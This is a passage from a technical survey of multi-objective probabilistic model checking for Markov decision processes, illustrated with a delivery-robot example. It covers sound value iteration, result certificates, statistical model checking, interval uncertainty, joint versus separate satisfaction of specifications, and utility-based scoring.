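The estimates rise from 0, so stopping early can leave them too low but, apart from rounding, never too high. Any point that the weighted-sum algorithm reports as achievable is therefore achievable. But the algorithm also uses its estimate of the largest weighted sum to rule out thresholds, and if that estimate is too low, the algorithm can reject thresholds that some strategy meets.

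One remedy is interval iteration, which also computes upper bounds that fall from 1, and stops when the lower and upper bounds are close. The upper bounds can get stuck in an end component, where states that lead to each other can all keep the value 1, so the program must handle end components separately. Optimistic value iteration instead guesses an upper bound slightly above the current estimates and tests it with another round. Hartmanns and colleagues consider value iteration, including this variant, a sensible default. *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk, 2026) extends converging lower and upper bounds to queries with several objectives.

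### Rounding and bugs

Standard floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.5 gets exactly 0.5. It may then report that a probability slightly above 0.5 meets a limit of 0.5. An error this small has no practical importance, but it can change the answer from "no" to "yes" when a threshold lies exactly on the Pareto curve, where users tend to check. Storm has an `--exact` option for users who don't want to rely on floating-point results.

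Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, also warn of ordinary programming bugs, algorithms whose designers don't know they are unsound, and errors in outside software such as commercial solvers. Van Wijk (2024), in *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, found several mistakes in leading model checkers, fixed most of them, and found more in the papers whose methods the thesis replicated. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, note that current multi-objective tools give inconsistent results on some models with end components.

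### Results that a second program can check

A certificate is extra output that makes a result easy to check, even if finding the result was hard. The program that checks the certificate can be short and simple, and users don't have to trust the model checker.

Chatterjee and colleagues provide certificates for a single probability or expected reward. To certify upper bounds, the model checker lists a value for every state. The values are all valid upper bounds if one round of value iteration raises none of them. For example, suppose the robot can avoid collisions with probability at most 0.95 once the way is clear, and the list has 0.96 for the waiting state. With p = 1/2, the update gives ½ · 0.95 + ½ · 0.96 = 0.955, which is lower than 0.96, so the bound is valid. A false bound of 0.94 would rise to 0.945 and fail the test. Lower bounds also need evidence that the run can make progress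 towards the target, because otherwise any value could pass the test at a state that leads only to itself. Chatterjee and colleagues proved these rules correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a verified checker from the proof.

Baier and colleagues give certificates for several ω-regular specifications at once. These certificates follow the reduction to absorbing states step by step. Constructing the product of the MDP and the automata needs no certificate, because the checker can compare the product directly with its definition.

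The next step divides the product into maximal end components. To show that a set of states is an end component, the certificate includes one state s* from the set and two numbers for every other state. The first number shows that the state can reach s*, because some action that stays in the set may lead to a state with a smaller number. The second shows in the same way that s* can reach the state. To show that the components are maximal, the certificate also includes a number for each component. Every action that leaves a component must have a positive probability of reaching a component with a smaller number. A strategy therefore can't move among several components forever, so they can't be parts of a larger one.

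The certificate must also justify which subsets of the specifications a run can satisfy in each component. For a "yes" answer, it lists a suitable end component for every subset it uses. For a "no" answer, it must show that none exists for the subsets it excludes, which means going through every choice of Rabin pairs. The certificate grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of specifications. Since finding a suitable end component is NP-complete, short proofs of absence are unlikely to exist in general.

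### Certifying "yes" and "no"

The remaining question is about reaching absorbing states. For a "yes" answer, the certificate is a list of expected visit counts, and the checker only has to substitute them into the linear inequalities. For the robot with both thresholds at 0.845, it can confirm that 2 steps in the waiting state and 0.5 visits each to routes A and B satisfy the balance equations and give a probability of 0.85 for each specification. It doesn't matter how the model checker found these numbers, because a wrong solution would violate an inequality.

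A "no" answer means that every strategy misses at least one threshold. Baier and colleagues call this the dual query, and they certify that it holds. The certificate has a weight zᵢ for each specification and a value x(s) for each state. The checker confirms that, for every action a in s,

x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) + Σ zᵢ · P(s, a, Ḡᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the non-absorbing next states and Ḡᵢ contains the absorbing states in which specification i is violated. If this holds everywhere, no strategy can bring the weighted sum of the violation probabilities below x at the starting state. The thresholds allow a weighted sum of at most Σ zᵢ(1 − rᵢ). If x at the starting state is larger than this, no strategy meets them all.

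In the previous section, weights of 0.5 ruled out the thresholds (0.90, 0.84) for the robot. The certificate adds the value x = 0.15 for every state. This passes the test because the weighted violation probability is 0.15 on routes A and B and 0.16 on route C, while the thresholds allow only 0.13. The weighted-sum algorithm produces such a certificate as a by-product. For a "yes" answer, the model checker has to compute the visit counts in an additional step.

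### Which part of the model matters

A certificate shows that an answer is right but may not help an engineer understand it. Baier and colleagues therefore also compute witnessing subsystems. A subsystem keeps some states of the MDP and deletes the rest, along with any runs that would enter a deleted state. If what remains still satisfies the query, it is a witness, and the whole MDP satisfies the query too. For the thresholds (0.9, 0.7), for example, we could delete any states that lie only on routes B and C, because route A alone meets both thresholds. For a "no" answer, the witness is a part of the model that is enough to make every strategy miss a threshold.

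Smaller witnesses are more useful. A mixed-integer linear program finds a small one by using a 0-1 variable for each state to record whether that state is kept. The result is as small as possible for "no" answers, but it may not be for "yes" answers because the method keeps or deletes each end component as a whole.

Certification usually added a moderate amount of time. Certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time for about 88% of 167 standard models. Some models with more than 15 million states or with many end components took almost twice as long or exceeded the ten-minute limit. In a test with 165 complete queries, certification at most doubled the time for many of them, but a few took much longer. All the certificates were valid, as expected, since the tool used exact arithmetic throughout.

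The certificates start from automata, so they would not reveal a mistake in translating an LTL formula into an automaton. They also cannot show that the MDP describes the real system correctly.

### Models too large to build

Some models have billions of states, too many to store. Statistical model checking instead simulates random runs and counts how many satisfy each specification. Simulating a run requires a strategy to choose the actions, and a table with one action per state would also be too large to store.

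D'Argenio and colleagues solve this problem by representing a pure strategy as a random 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with several actions, the simulator feeds this number and the state into a hash function, and the output determines the action. The output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The simulator also tracks which targets the run has visited, so the strategy can take them into account. The memory required doesn't depend on the number of states.

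For each strategy, the simulator uses one set of runs to estimate the probability of satisfying each specification, with a confidence interval for each estimate. Together the intervals form a box around the vector of estimated probabilities. The algorithm takes the corner of each box where every probability is lowest, and reports these points, their mixtures and everything below them as achievable.

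To be 95% certain that all the reported points are achievable, the algorithm divides the 5% allowance for error among the intervals. The robot's three routes and two specifications give six intervals, so each may be wrong with probability 0.05/6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating each probability to within 0.005 takes about 110,000 runs per route. Comparing the A–B mixture with route C needs about this precision, because 0.005 is half the difference between 0.85 and 0.84.

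The algorithm spends half of its runs looking for promising strategies and then evaluates the chosen ones with new runs, because reusing the first runs would favour strategies that did well by chance. The guarantee also requires valid confidence intervals. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) found that many tools use methods whose intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows.

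### Why sampling can miss Pareto points

The guarantee covers only the points that the algorithm reports, and a better strategy may exist that it never sampled. A model with 20 choices between two actions has 2²⁰ pure memoryless strategies, or about a million. If only one of them attains a certain vertex of the Pareto curve, a sample of 10,000 strategies has about a 1% chance of including it, and more runs per strategy would not raise that chance.

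Sampling can therefore show that thresholds are achievable but not that they are unachievable. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that bounding the part that sampling misses would require knowing how likely a sample is to include an optimal strategy, and that finding this out is essentially as hard as solving the original problem. They also describe a version that samples indefinitely. In theory, it eventually encloses the true curve between two bounds, but the user cannot tell when this has happened.

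They tested their methods on 40 versions of 15 models. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the reported points must improve to cover the true curve. A factor of 1.02 corresponds to an ε-approximate curve with ε = 0.02. The ranges reflect different settings of the sampling algorithm.

| Model | Objectives | States | Conventional model checking | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
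| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 2,400 | 0.4 s | 1.7–3.5 s | 1.02–1.34 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s–8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
| Mars rover | 2 | 1.38 million | 1.3 min | 1.5–9.7 s | 15.4–43.9 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Fruit tree | 2 | about 2.7 billion | over 1 hour | 2.7–11 s | unknown |
| Resource gathering | 2 | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | – |

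Sampling worked well on the fruit trees with a known curve, where most strategies are close to optimal, and was fast on some models that conventional tools could not handle. But a fast result may be far from the true curve, as with the Mars rover. For the largest models, nobody knows how good the results are, because there is no known true curve to compare them with. Trying many strategies with few runs each usually helped. For example, 3,333 strategies with 30 runs each did better than 100 strategies with 1,000 runs each.

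### Errors in the transition probabilities

Both conventional and statistical model checking assume that the model's transition probabilities are correct. In practice they often come from measurements or simulations. To see how much a small error matters, let P be the model's probabilities and P′ the true ones. We measure the difference between them at each step by the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(s, a, s′) − P′(s, a, s′)|,

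where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any set of next states. Suppose it is at most ε for every state and action.

Now run the same strategy in the model and in the real system side by side, using the same random numbers for the strategy's own choices. As long as the two histories are identical, the strategy takes the same action in both. We can then draw the two next states in such a way that they differ with probability at most ε, while each still has the right distribution. The probability that the histories differ at some point in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is at most Tε. If they never differ, both runs satisfy exactly the same specifications. So for every specification φ that is decided within T steps,

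|Pr_σ(φ) − Pr′_σ(φ)| ≤ Tε.

The bound holds for every strategy, including those with memory and randomization. Each coordinate of a satisfaction vector therefore changes by at most Tε, so any vector of thresholds achievable in the model is achievable in reality after we lower each threshold by Tε.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the shift can be 0.01, which is as large as the lead of the A–B mixture over route C (0.85 against 0.84). Even half that error could make them equal if the mixture's true probabilities are lower than in the model and route C's are higher. Errors this small are hard to rule out, because estimating a transition probability near 0.5 to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 96 million observations.

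The bound is nearly tight. If the model of a corridor has no risk of collision but the real risk is 0.0001 per step, the probability of a collision within 100 steps is 0.00995. If the robot drives forever, it eventually collides with probability 1, although the model gives 0. A guarantee without a time limit may therefore depend entirely on tiny transition probabilities. If a run is decided after a random number of steps, we can replace T in the bound with the expected number of steps in the model.

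### Strategies that allow for uncertainty

The bound Tε treats every error as equally harmful. Including the uncertainty in the model is more precise. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) gives each transition a range of possible probabilities. After the strategy chooses an action, an imaginary opponent called nature picks any distribution that fits the ranges. Nature's choice may depend on the whole history and may differ each time.

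Thresholds are achievable in this setting if a single strategy meets all of them whatever nature does. In an example by Hahn and colleagues, action a earns a reward of 3 and reaches a target with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, while action b earns 1 and reaches it with probability between 2/5 and 3/5. Only the lower ends count towards a guarantee, so the controller can choose a if 1/3 is enough but must choose b to guarantee 2/5. Randomizing between the actions gives values in between. No strategy guarantees a probability above 2/5, although either action might do better.

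Value iteration needs only one change, which is to calculate the worst distribution for each action before comparing the actions. It gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the rest to the states with the lowest values, as far as their ranges allow. Grand-Clément shows that such calculations are efficient if nature's choices in different states are independent. Assuming independence can be too pessimistic. For example, if all the uncertainty comes from how slippery the floor is, the floor can't be slippery for one action and dry for another.

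Hahn and colleagues applied their method to a robot moving among obstacles, with 204 states and four actions in each. The transition probabilities were ranges because the robot's exact position within a grid cell was unknown. One strategy guaranteed reaching the target with probability 0.95 and an expected distance of at most 50 steps. Another lowered the guaranteed probability to 0.66 but also lowered the limit on expected distance to 25 steps. The results of 500 simulations of each strategy were consistent with the guarantees, but this is a weak test because the simulated robot did not face the worst case at every step.

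### One choice by nature or several

For a list of lower bounds, it makes no difference whether nature has to choose the same transition probabilities against every specification, even though the real system has only one set of them. The bounds all hold under every choice by nature exactly when each bound holds under every choice.

Taking the worst case for each specification separately can understate the guaranteed sum of their probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot has only one route, on which it satisfies both specifications with probability 0.70 and exactly one with probability 0.30. Nature decides how to divide the 0.30 between the specifications, but each must get at least 0.05. The satisfaction vector can then be anything from (0.95, 0.75) to (0.75, 0.95), the same range as when the robot could mix routes A and B. When the robot controlled the mixture, it could secure 0.85 for each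 specification, but now it can guarantee only 0.75 for each. The two probabilities still add up to 1.70 whatever nature does. The separate worst cases add up to only 1.50 because no single choice by nature produces both.

This causes a problem for the algorithm of Hahn and colleagues. It finds the strategy with the best worst-case weighted sum, then calculates all the probabilities under the single choice by nature that is worst for that sum. With weights (0.6, 0.4), the worst choice in this example gives probabilities (0.75, 0.95), and the algorithm accepts these thresholds as achievable. It should reject them, because a different choice by nature would lower the second probability to 0.75.

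A designer can avoid such false answers by taking the strategy the algorithm finds and calculating each specification's worst case separately. This gives (0.75, 0.75) here, which the robot can guarantee. The algorithm's "no" answers remain valid, because the worst case of a weighted sum is never lower than the weighted sum of the separate worst cases. However, the inner and outer bounds may no longer meet, so the algorithm may leave some thresholds between them undecided.

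## Joint and separate satisfaction when violations are correlated

Even an exact satisfaction vector leaves out how often the same run satisfies several specifications. If the delivery robot tosses a fair coin to choose between routes A and B, it avoids collisions with probability 0.85 and reaches the depot with probability 0.85, but it does both on only 70% of its runs. On route C, each probability is 0.84, but the robot does both on 84% of its runs. An operator who counts only deliveries without a collision would therefore choose C, although it is not on the Pareto curve.

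### Two readings of one demand

The demand "satisfy both specifications with probability at least 0.8" is ambiguous. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) defines two readings of it for MDPs that give several rewards at every step. A run meets requirement i if the long-run average of reward i is at least vᵢ.

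In the conjunctive reading, each requirement has its own probability threshold rᵢ, and the strategy σ must achieve

Pr_σ(average of reward i ≥ vᵢ) ≥ rᵢ for every i.

In the joint reading, a single threshold r applies to the runs that meet every requirement at once:

Pr_σ(average of reward i ≥ vᵢ for every i) ≥ r.

When the objectives are temporal-logic specifications instead of rewards, the conjunctive reading requires separate satisfaction, expressed as the list of thresholds in an achievability query. The joint reading requires joint satisfaction, expressed as a single threshold on Pr_σ(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₖ). The name "conjunctive" can mislead because it refers to the "and" between the probability bounds, not between the specifications.

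Under the conjunctive reading, the set of runs that meet one requirement may not overlap with the set that meet another. In one example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the MDP has a single state and n actions, and action i gives 1 in reward i and 0 in all the others. Each reward must average 1 with probability at least 1/n. A run that averages 1 in one reward averages 0 in the rest, so the controller has to divide the runs into n groups of probability 1/n, one for each reward. This meets every separate threshold, but the probability that a single run averages 1 in all the rewards is 0.

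The same thing happens in the three-action MDP from the first section. Its third action reaches P₁ with probability 0.5 and P₂ with probability 0.5, and every run under it reaches exactly one target. The first action reaches P₁ but never P₂, so no run continues from P₁ to P₂. Likewise, the second action reaches P₂ but never P₁, so no run continues from P₂ to P₁. Etessami and colleagues describe the third action as "reaching both with probability 0.5", which could be misread to mean that half of the runs reach both targets. An action that led to both targets on half of the runs and to neither on the other half would have the same satisfaction vector.

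The two readings agree if every threshold is 1, because events that each have probability 1 also happen together with probability 1.

### What the separate probabilities imply

Let p₁, …, pₖ be the separate probabilities and q the joint probability. A run that doesn't satisfy everything violates at least one specification, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the violation probabilities 1 − pᵢ. Therefore

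q ≥ p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1).

Every run that satisfies all the specifications satisfies the least likely one, so the joint probability q is at most the smallest pᵢ. It equals this upper bound if every run that violates any specification also violates the least likely one, and the lower bound if no run violates more than one.

| Strategy | Avoids collisions | Reaches the depot | Lower bound | Joint probability | Upper bound |
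|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A or B, by fair coin | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The coin toss and route C have almost the same satisfaction vector, but their joint probabilities lie at opposite ends of the possible range.

Chatterjee and colleagues use the lower bound in their main example. Two requirements each have a threshold of 0.8, so at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 of the runs must meet both. Their strategy meets both on exactly 0.6 of the runs, only the first on 0.2 and only the second on 0.2. It must also achieve certain expected rewards, and any strategy that achieves these and meets both thresholds needs some runs of all three types.

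If a strategy satisfies one of two specifications with probability 1, the upper and lower bounds on the joint probability coincide, so the vector of separate probabilities determines it. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) describes an MDP in which one strategy reaches target F₁ with certainty and F₂ with probability 1/3, so it reaches both with probability 1/3. Another strategy has the vector (1/3, 1) and the same joint probability. Choosing between the two strategies with a fair coin gives the vector (2/3, 2/3). The joint probability is still 1/3, but this vector is consistent with any value from 1/3 to 2/3.

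The range of possible joint probabilities grows with the number of specifications. If ten specifications each hold with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is between 0.90 and 0.99. For a hundred specifications, it is between 0 and 0.99. If violations were independent, the joint probability would be about 0.904 for ten specifications and 0.366 for a hundred.

For two specifications, q is the only number needed besides p₁ and p₂. A run satisfies only the first with probability p₁ − q, only the second with probability p₂ − q, and neither with probability 1 − p₁ − p₂ + q. With k specifications there are 2ᵏ satisfaction patterns, whose probabilities add up to 1, so a full description takes 2ᵏ − 1 numbers. That is 7 for three specifications and 1,023 for ten.

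### Where the correlation comes from

The covariance q − p₁p₂ is the joint probability minus the value it would have if the specifications were independent. It is positive if runs tend to satisfy both specifications or violate both. Route C has a covariance of 0.84 − 0.84² = 0.1344, and routes A and B each have −0.0125.

Positively correlated violations often have a common cause. On route C, a collision also ends the delivery, so one event violates both specifications. A broken camera could also lead to both violations, because a robot that can't see may hit things and lose its way. Extra safeguards therefore add little if they all fail for the same reason.

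Violations are often negatively correlated when the specifications compete for a limited resource. A server that spends its time on client 1 leaves client 2 waiting. A robot that drives slowly avoids people but may run out of battery before it reaches the depot. That violation also makes a collision less likely, because the robot has stopped.

Randomization also adds negative correlation. The covariance of a mixture is the average covariance of its parts plus a term for the differences between their satisfaction probabilities. Route A is 0.10 above the average of 0.85 for avoiding collisions and 0.10 below it for reaching the depot, and route B is the reverse. The extra term is therefore 0.10 · (−0.10) = −0.01, which lowers the covariance from −0.0125 to −0.0225. With two specifications, a coin toss between two different points on the Pareto curve always adds a negative term, because the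 strategy that is better for one specification is worse for the other.

### The cost of the union bound

In optimisation and control theory, a limit on the probability of violating any of several constraints is called a joint chance constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most work on learning safe strategies relies on approximations or assumptions rather than solving such constraints directly. A common approximation is the lower bound on q derived above, known as the union bound, or as Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality.

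In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), the designer divides the total permitted risk among the constraints and requires each violation probability to stay within its share. Any strategy that meets these separate limits also meets the joint limit, however the violations are correlated. Equal shares are the simplest choice, and *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses them for one of the methods it considers.

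Suppose the robot's operator wants a joint probability of at least 0.80. Splitting the permitted risk of 0.20 equally requires a probability of 0.90 for each specification, and any other split also requires the two probabilities to add up to at least 1.80. No strategy has a sum above 1.70, so a designer who relied on the union bound would conclude that the target is unachievable, even though route C exceeds it with 0.84. The highest joint probability that can be confirmed with the union bound here is 0.70.

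*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes the approximation as quite conservative in practice even with the best shares, and *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) adds that strong dependence between requirements makes it more conservative. However, the union bound overstates the probability of violating at least one specification by a factor of at most k, because that probability is never below the largest single violation probability. Route C is the worst case for k = 2, where the bound gives 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 and the true value is 0.16. A factor of two matters a great deal at these probabilities, but much less when the designer allows one violation in a thousand runs and the strategy has one in a million.

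The factor can be much larger if there is one constraint for each time step. To limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, some methods add up the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step. If a robot enters a forbidden area with probability 0.02 and stays there for ten steps, the sum is 0.2, which is ten times too high. A model checker avoids this overcounting because the automaton for G ¬bad records only whether a violation has occurred.

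The union bound is even looser if each separate probability is a worst case. If someone else chooses the robot's route, the separate minima of 0.75 guarantee a joint probability of only 0.50, although the actual joint probability is at least 0.70 on every route. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) describes a similar problem for risks estimated from data. The sum of the upper estimates is an easy bound on the joint risk, but it is calculated as if every individual risk were as high as its estimate allows.

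The joint chance constraint can also be reformulated exactly. If each constraint has the form hᵢ ≤ 0, all of them hold exactly when the largest hᵢ is at most 0. *Event Constrained Programming* notes that a single chance constraint on this maximum is therefore equivalent to the joint one. In temporal logic, joining the specifications with "and" likewise gives a single formula that holds exactly when all of them do.

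### Adding the joint probability as a specification

We can add φ₁ ∧ φ₂ as a third specification with its own probability. This requires no new automaton, because the linear program already has a separate absorbing state for each set of specifications that a run can end up satisfying. The joint probability is the total flow into the states whose set contains both specifications. In the robot example's linear program, this flow is y₁₂, and we impose a joint threshold by adding the inequality y₁₂ ≥ r₁₂.

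The set of achievable vectors remains convex, because the coin-toss argument applies to any event that has a probability, including this one. With the joint probability as the last entry, the robot's three routes have the vectors

A: (0.95, 0.75, 0.70), B: (0.75, 0.95, 0.70), C: (0.84, 0.84, 0.84).

Every mixture of A and B has a joint probability of 0.70, so none dominates C any more. The Pareto curve is now a triangle with the three routes as its corners. The weighted-sum algorithm also finds C. With weights of 7/15, 7/15 and 1/15, all three routes tie at 0.84. If the weight on the joint probability is any greater and the other two weights are equal, C is the only optimum.

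Suppose the robot takes route C with probability c and otherwise tosses a fair coin between A and B. Each separate probability is then 0.85 − 0.01c, and the joint probability is 0.70 + 0.14c. With c = 0.5, and so 0.25 for each of A and B, the separate probabilities are

0.25 · 0.95 + 0.25 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.84 = 0.845,

and the joint probability is 0.5 · 0.70 + 0.5 · 0.84 = 0.77.

With both thresholds at 0.845, the earlier linear program allowed any c from 0 to 0.5. Maximising y₁₂ under the same thresholds gives c = 0.5 and raises joint satisfaction by seven percentage points.

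If only the joint probability matters, the problem has a single objective, so some pure strategy is optimal. For the robot, that strategy is route C.

### Many specifications

In the mean-payoff setting of Chatterjee and colleagues, the joint reading is easier to compute. Their linear program for separate thresholds has a copy of its long-run variables for every satisfaction pattern, so it grows exponentially with the number n of rewards. A single joint threshold needs only two copies, one for the runs that meet every requirement and one for all other runs, so the program can be solved in time polynomial in n and the size of the MDP. If the strategy may update its memory at random, three memory states are enough to come arbitrarily close to the required values for a joint threshold, whereas separate thresholds may need at least n states and never need more than 2ⁿ + 1.

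Combining joint and separate thresholds makes the problem NP-hard. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with an MDP that encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not y". The MDP is a ring with one state for each variable, where the controller chooses "true" or "false" each time round. For each variable, the separate thresholds require that a run choose "true" as often as possible with probability at least 1/2, and likewise for "false". No run can do both, so half of the runs must choose "true" essentially every time and the other half "false". A run therefore can't treat a variable as true in one clause and false in another. A joint threshold then requires at least half of the runs to make every clause true, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution. The proof needs both kinds of threshold, so it doesn't show whether the exponential growth is unavoidable for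 separate thresholds alone.

The advantage of the joint reading does not extend to temporal logic in general. Randour and colleagues' proof of PSPACE-hardness uses targets that the run must reach with probability 1. The two readings are equivalent for such targets, so the joint version is just as hard.

### When visit counts preserve joint probabilities

Etessami and colleagues prove that normalised visit counts give a suitable memoryless strategy, and their proof covers each absorbing target individually. Each set of specifications has its own absorbing state, so the strategy preserves the joint probabilities as well as the separate ones.

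This depends on the states recording what the run has already done. Suppose a robot gets through a corridor without a collision with probability 0.5 and then comes to a junction, where it can drive to the depot or to a charging station. Consider three strategies:

- The robot goes to the depot only if it has not collided. The joint probability is 0.5.
- The robot goes to the depot only if it has collided. The joint probability is 0.
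- The robot tosses a fair coin at the junction. The joint probability is 0.25.

If the junction is a single state, all three strategies have the same visit counts and the same satisfaction vector, (0.5, 0.5). Normalising these counts always gives the coin toss, even if the counts came from the first strategy. In the product with the automata, the junction becomes two states, one for a robot that has collided and one for a robot that has not. The three strategies then have different visit counts, and the memoryless strategy obtained by normalising each strategy's counts preserves its joint probability.

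If a joint probability must not exceed a limit, each absorbing state must represent exactly the specifications that the run satisfies. Gerlach and colleagues use absorbing states this way for equality constraints.

### Ratios and products of probabilities

The conditional probability that the robot reaches the depot, given that it does not collide with anything, is q/p₁. This is about 0.737 on route A, 0.933 on route B and 1 on route C. It can't replace the joint probability because it ignores runs in which the robot collides. On route C, it is 1 even though the robot collides in 16% of runs.

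When a route is chosen at random, the conditional probability is not generally the average of the routes' conditional probabilities. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.824, while the average of the two routes' values is 0.835. Maximising q and p₁ separately and then dividing also fails to give the maximum conditional probability. The largest q is 0.84, on route C, and the largest p₁ is 0.95, on route A, so their ratio is about 0.884, but route C attains 1.

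A fixed threshold is still easy to handle. If p₁ is positive, q/p₁ is at least λ exactly when

q − λp₁ ≥ 0,

which is linear and can go straight into the linear program. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, use this to find the optimum by bisection. They guess a value of λ and compute the largest possible q − λp₁. If it is positive, the optimum is higher than the guess, and if it is negative, the optimum is lower. Suppose the robot has only routes A and B. For λ = 0.9 the maximum is 0.025, and for λ = 0.95 it is −0.0125, so the optimum lies between them. Further guesses close in on 0.933.

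An older method sends every run that can no longer meet the condition back to the start, as if repeating an experiment until the condition holds. These restarts create loops that slow value iteration. Češka and colleagues avoid the loops, and their method was several orders of magnitude faster on some benchmarks.

Requirements on independence or covariance are harder because they contain the product p₁p₂. Suppose the operator requires a covariance of at least −0.02. Routes A and B each meet this requirement, with a covariance of −0.0125, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives −0.0225, which does not. The set of vectors given by the strategies that meet the requirement is therefore not convex, so no list of linear inequalities can describe it. Exact independence, q = p₁p₂, has the same problem. As c rises in the mixture with route C, the covariance goes from −0.0225 to 0.1344 and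 is 0 only when c is about 0.143.

With two specifications, we can avoid this problem by searching over values of p₁. If we fix p₁ at x, the covariance becomes q − x · p₂, which is linear, so we can solve one linear program for each of many values of x. With more specifications, we have to fix more values, and the number of programs grows quickly. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) finds a similar jump in difficulty in logics for reasoning about probabilities, without any MDP. Once such a logic allows even simple statements that two events are independent, reasoning in it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

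### Which reading fits which question

Joint satisfaction is the right requirement when a run is useful only if it meets every specification. For example, a customer who wants an undamaged parcel gains nothing from a robot that arrives after a crash or stays intact but never arrives. An operator who must report how many missions ended without a violation also needs joint satisfaction.

Separate satisfaction fits better if different people depend on different specifications. Each client of a server wants a response to its own requests, regardless of whether the other client gets one on the same run. Separate thresholds are also necessary if the required probabilities differ, because a single joint threshold can't express them. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a download service with a free and a premium version. At least 60% of free connections must run at 0.8 Mbps or more. For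 premium connections, at least 95% must reach 5 Mbps and at least 80% must reach 8 Mbps. The two premium thresholds also ensure that at least 80% of premium connections reach both speeds, because every connection that reaches 8 Mbps also reaches 5 Mbps.

Some operators need to consider both separate and joint satisfaction. Suppose the robot must avoid collisions with probability at least 0.90. Mixing routes A and B then maximises the probability of reaching the depot, at 0.80, but the probability of reaching it without a collision is only 0.70. If the operator maximises this joint probability instead, the robot takes route A with probability 6/11 and route C otherwise. The probability of reaching the depot falls to 0.79, but the probability of reaching it without a collision rises to 0.76.

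With backup systems, it may be enough that at least one specification holds, as when a robot should warn pedestrians with a light or a horn. This requirement is itself a specification, φ₁ ∨ φ₂, with probability p₁ + p₂ − q, and we can add it to the linear program in the same way. For fixed p₁ and p₂, negative correlation raises this probability. If the routes' probabilities applied to the light and horn, at least one would work on every run of A and B, but both would fail on 16% of runs of C.

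## When adding up utilities across specifications is justified

An operator who demands joint satisfaction gives a delivery robot no credit for avoiding collisions if it never arrives, while one who adds up the separate probabilities gives it the same credit for avoiding collisions whether or not it arrives. Many operators would want something in between. Utility theory offers a way to describe these attitudes and to test which one an operator has.

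### Utilities for satisfaction patterns

A utility function u assigns a number to each satisfaction pattern S, the set of specifications that a run satisfies. The expected utility of a strategy σ is

E_σ(u) = Σ u(S) · Pr_σ(S),

where the sum runs over all 2ᵏ patterns and Pr_σ(S) is the probability that a run satisfies the specifications in S and no others.

This way of scoring strategies goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem is about lotteries. Here, a lottery is a probability distribution over patterns, and every strategy yields one. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries, ranks them consistently, considers no lottery infinitely better than another, and keeps the same preference between two lotteries when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery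 with the higher expected utility. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so with two specifications we can give "both" a utility of 1 and "neither" 0.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, describe a way to find the other utilities. For a run that avoids collisions but never reaches the depot, the analyst offers the operator a choice between that result for certain and a lottery that satisfies both specifications with probability α and neither otherwise. The analyst varies α until the operator is indifferent. Since satisfying both has utility 1 and satisfying neither has utility 0, the lottery has expected utility α, so the run also has utility α.

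The probability of satisfying a single specification φ is an expected utility. If u is 1 for every pattern that contains φ and 0 for the rest, then E_σ(u) = Pr_σ(φ). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) defines the goal of satisfying an LTL formula this way. Maximising Pr_σ(φ) is therefore right for someone who cares only whether φ holds, and maximising the joint probability is right for someone who cares only whether all the specifications hold.

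An additive utility gives each specification a weight wᵢ and adds up the weights of those that a run satisfies. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

E_σ(u) = w₁ · Pr_σ(φ₁) + … + wₖ · Pr_σ(φₖ).

Unlike the weights in the algorithm for the Pareto curve, these state how much each specification is worth.

### Fishburn's theorem

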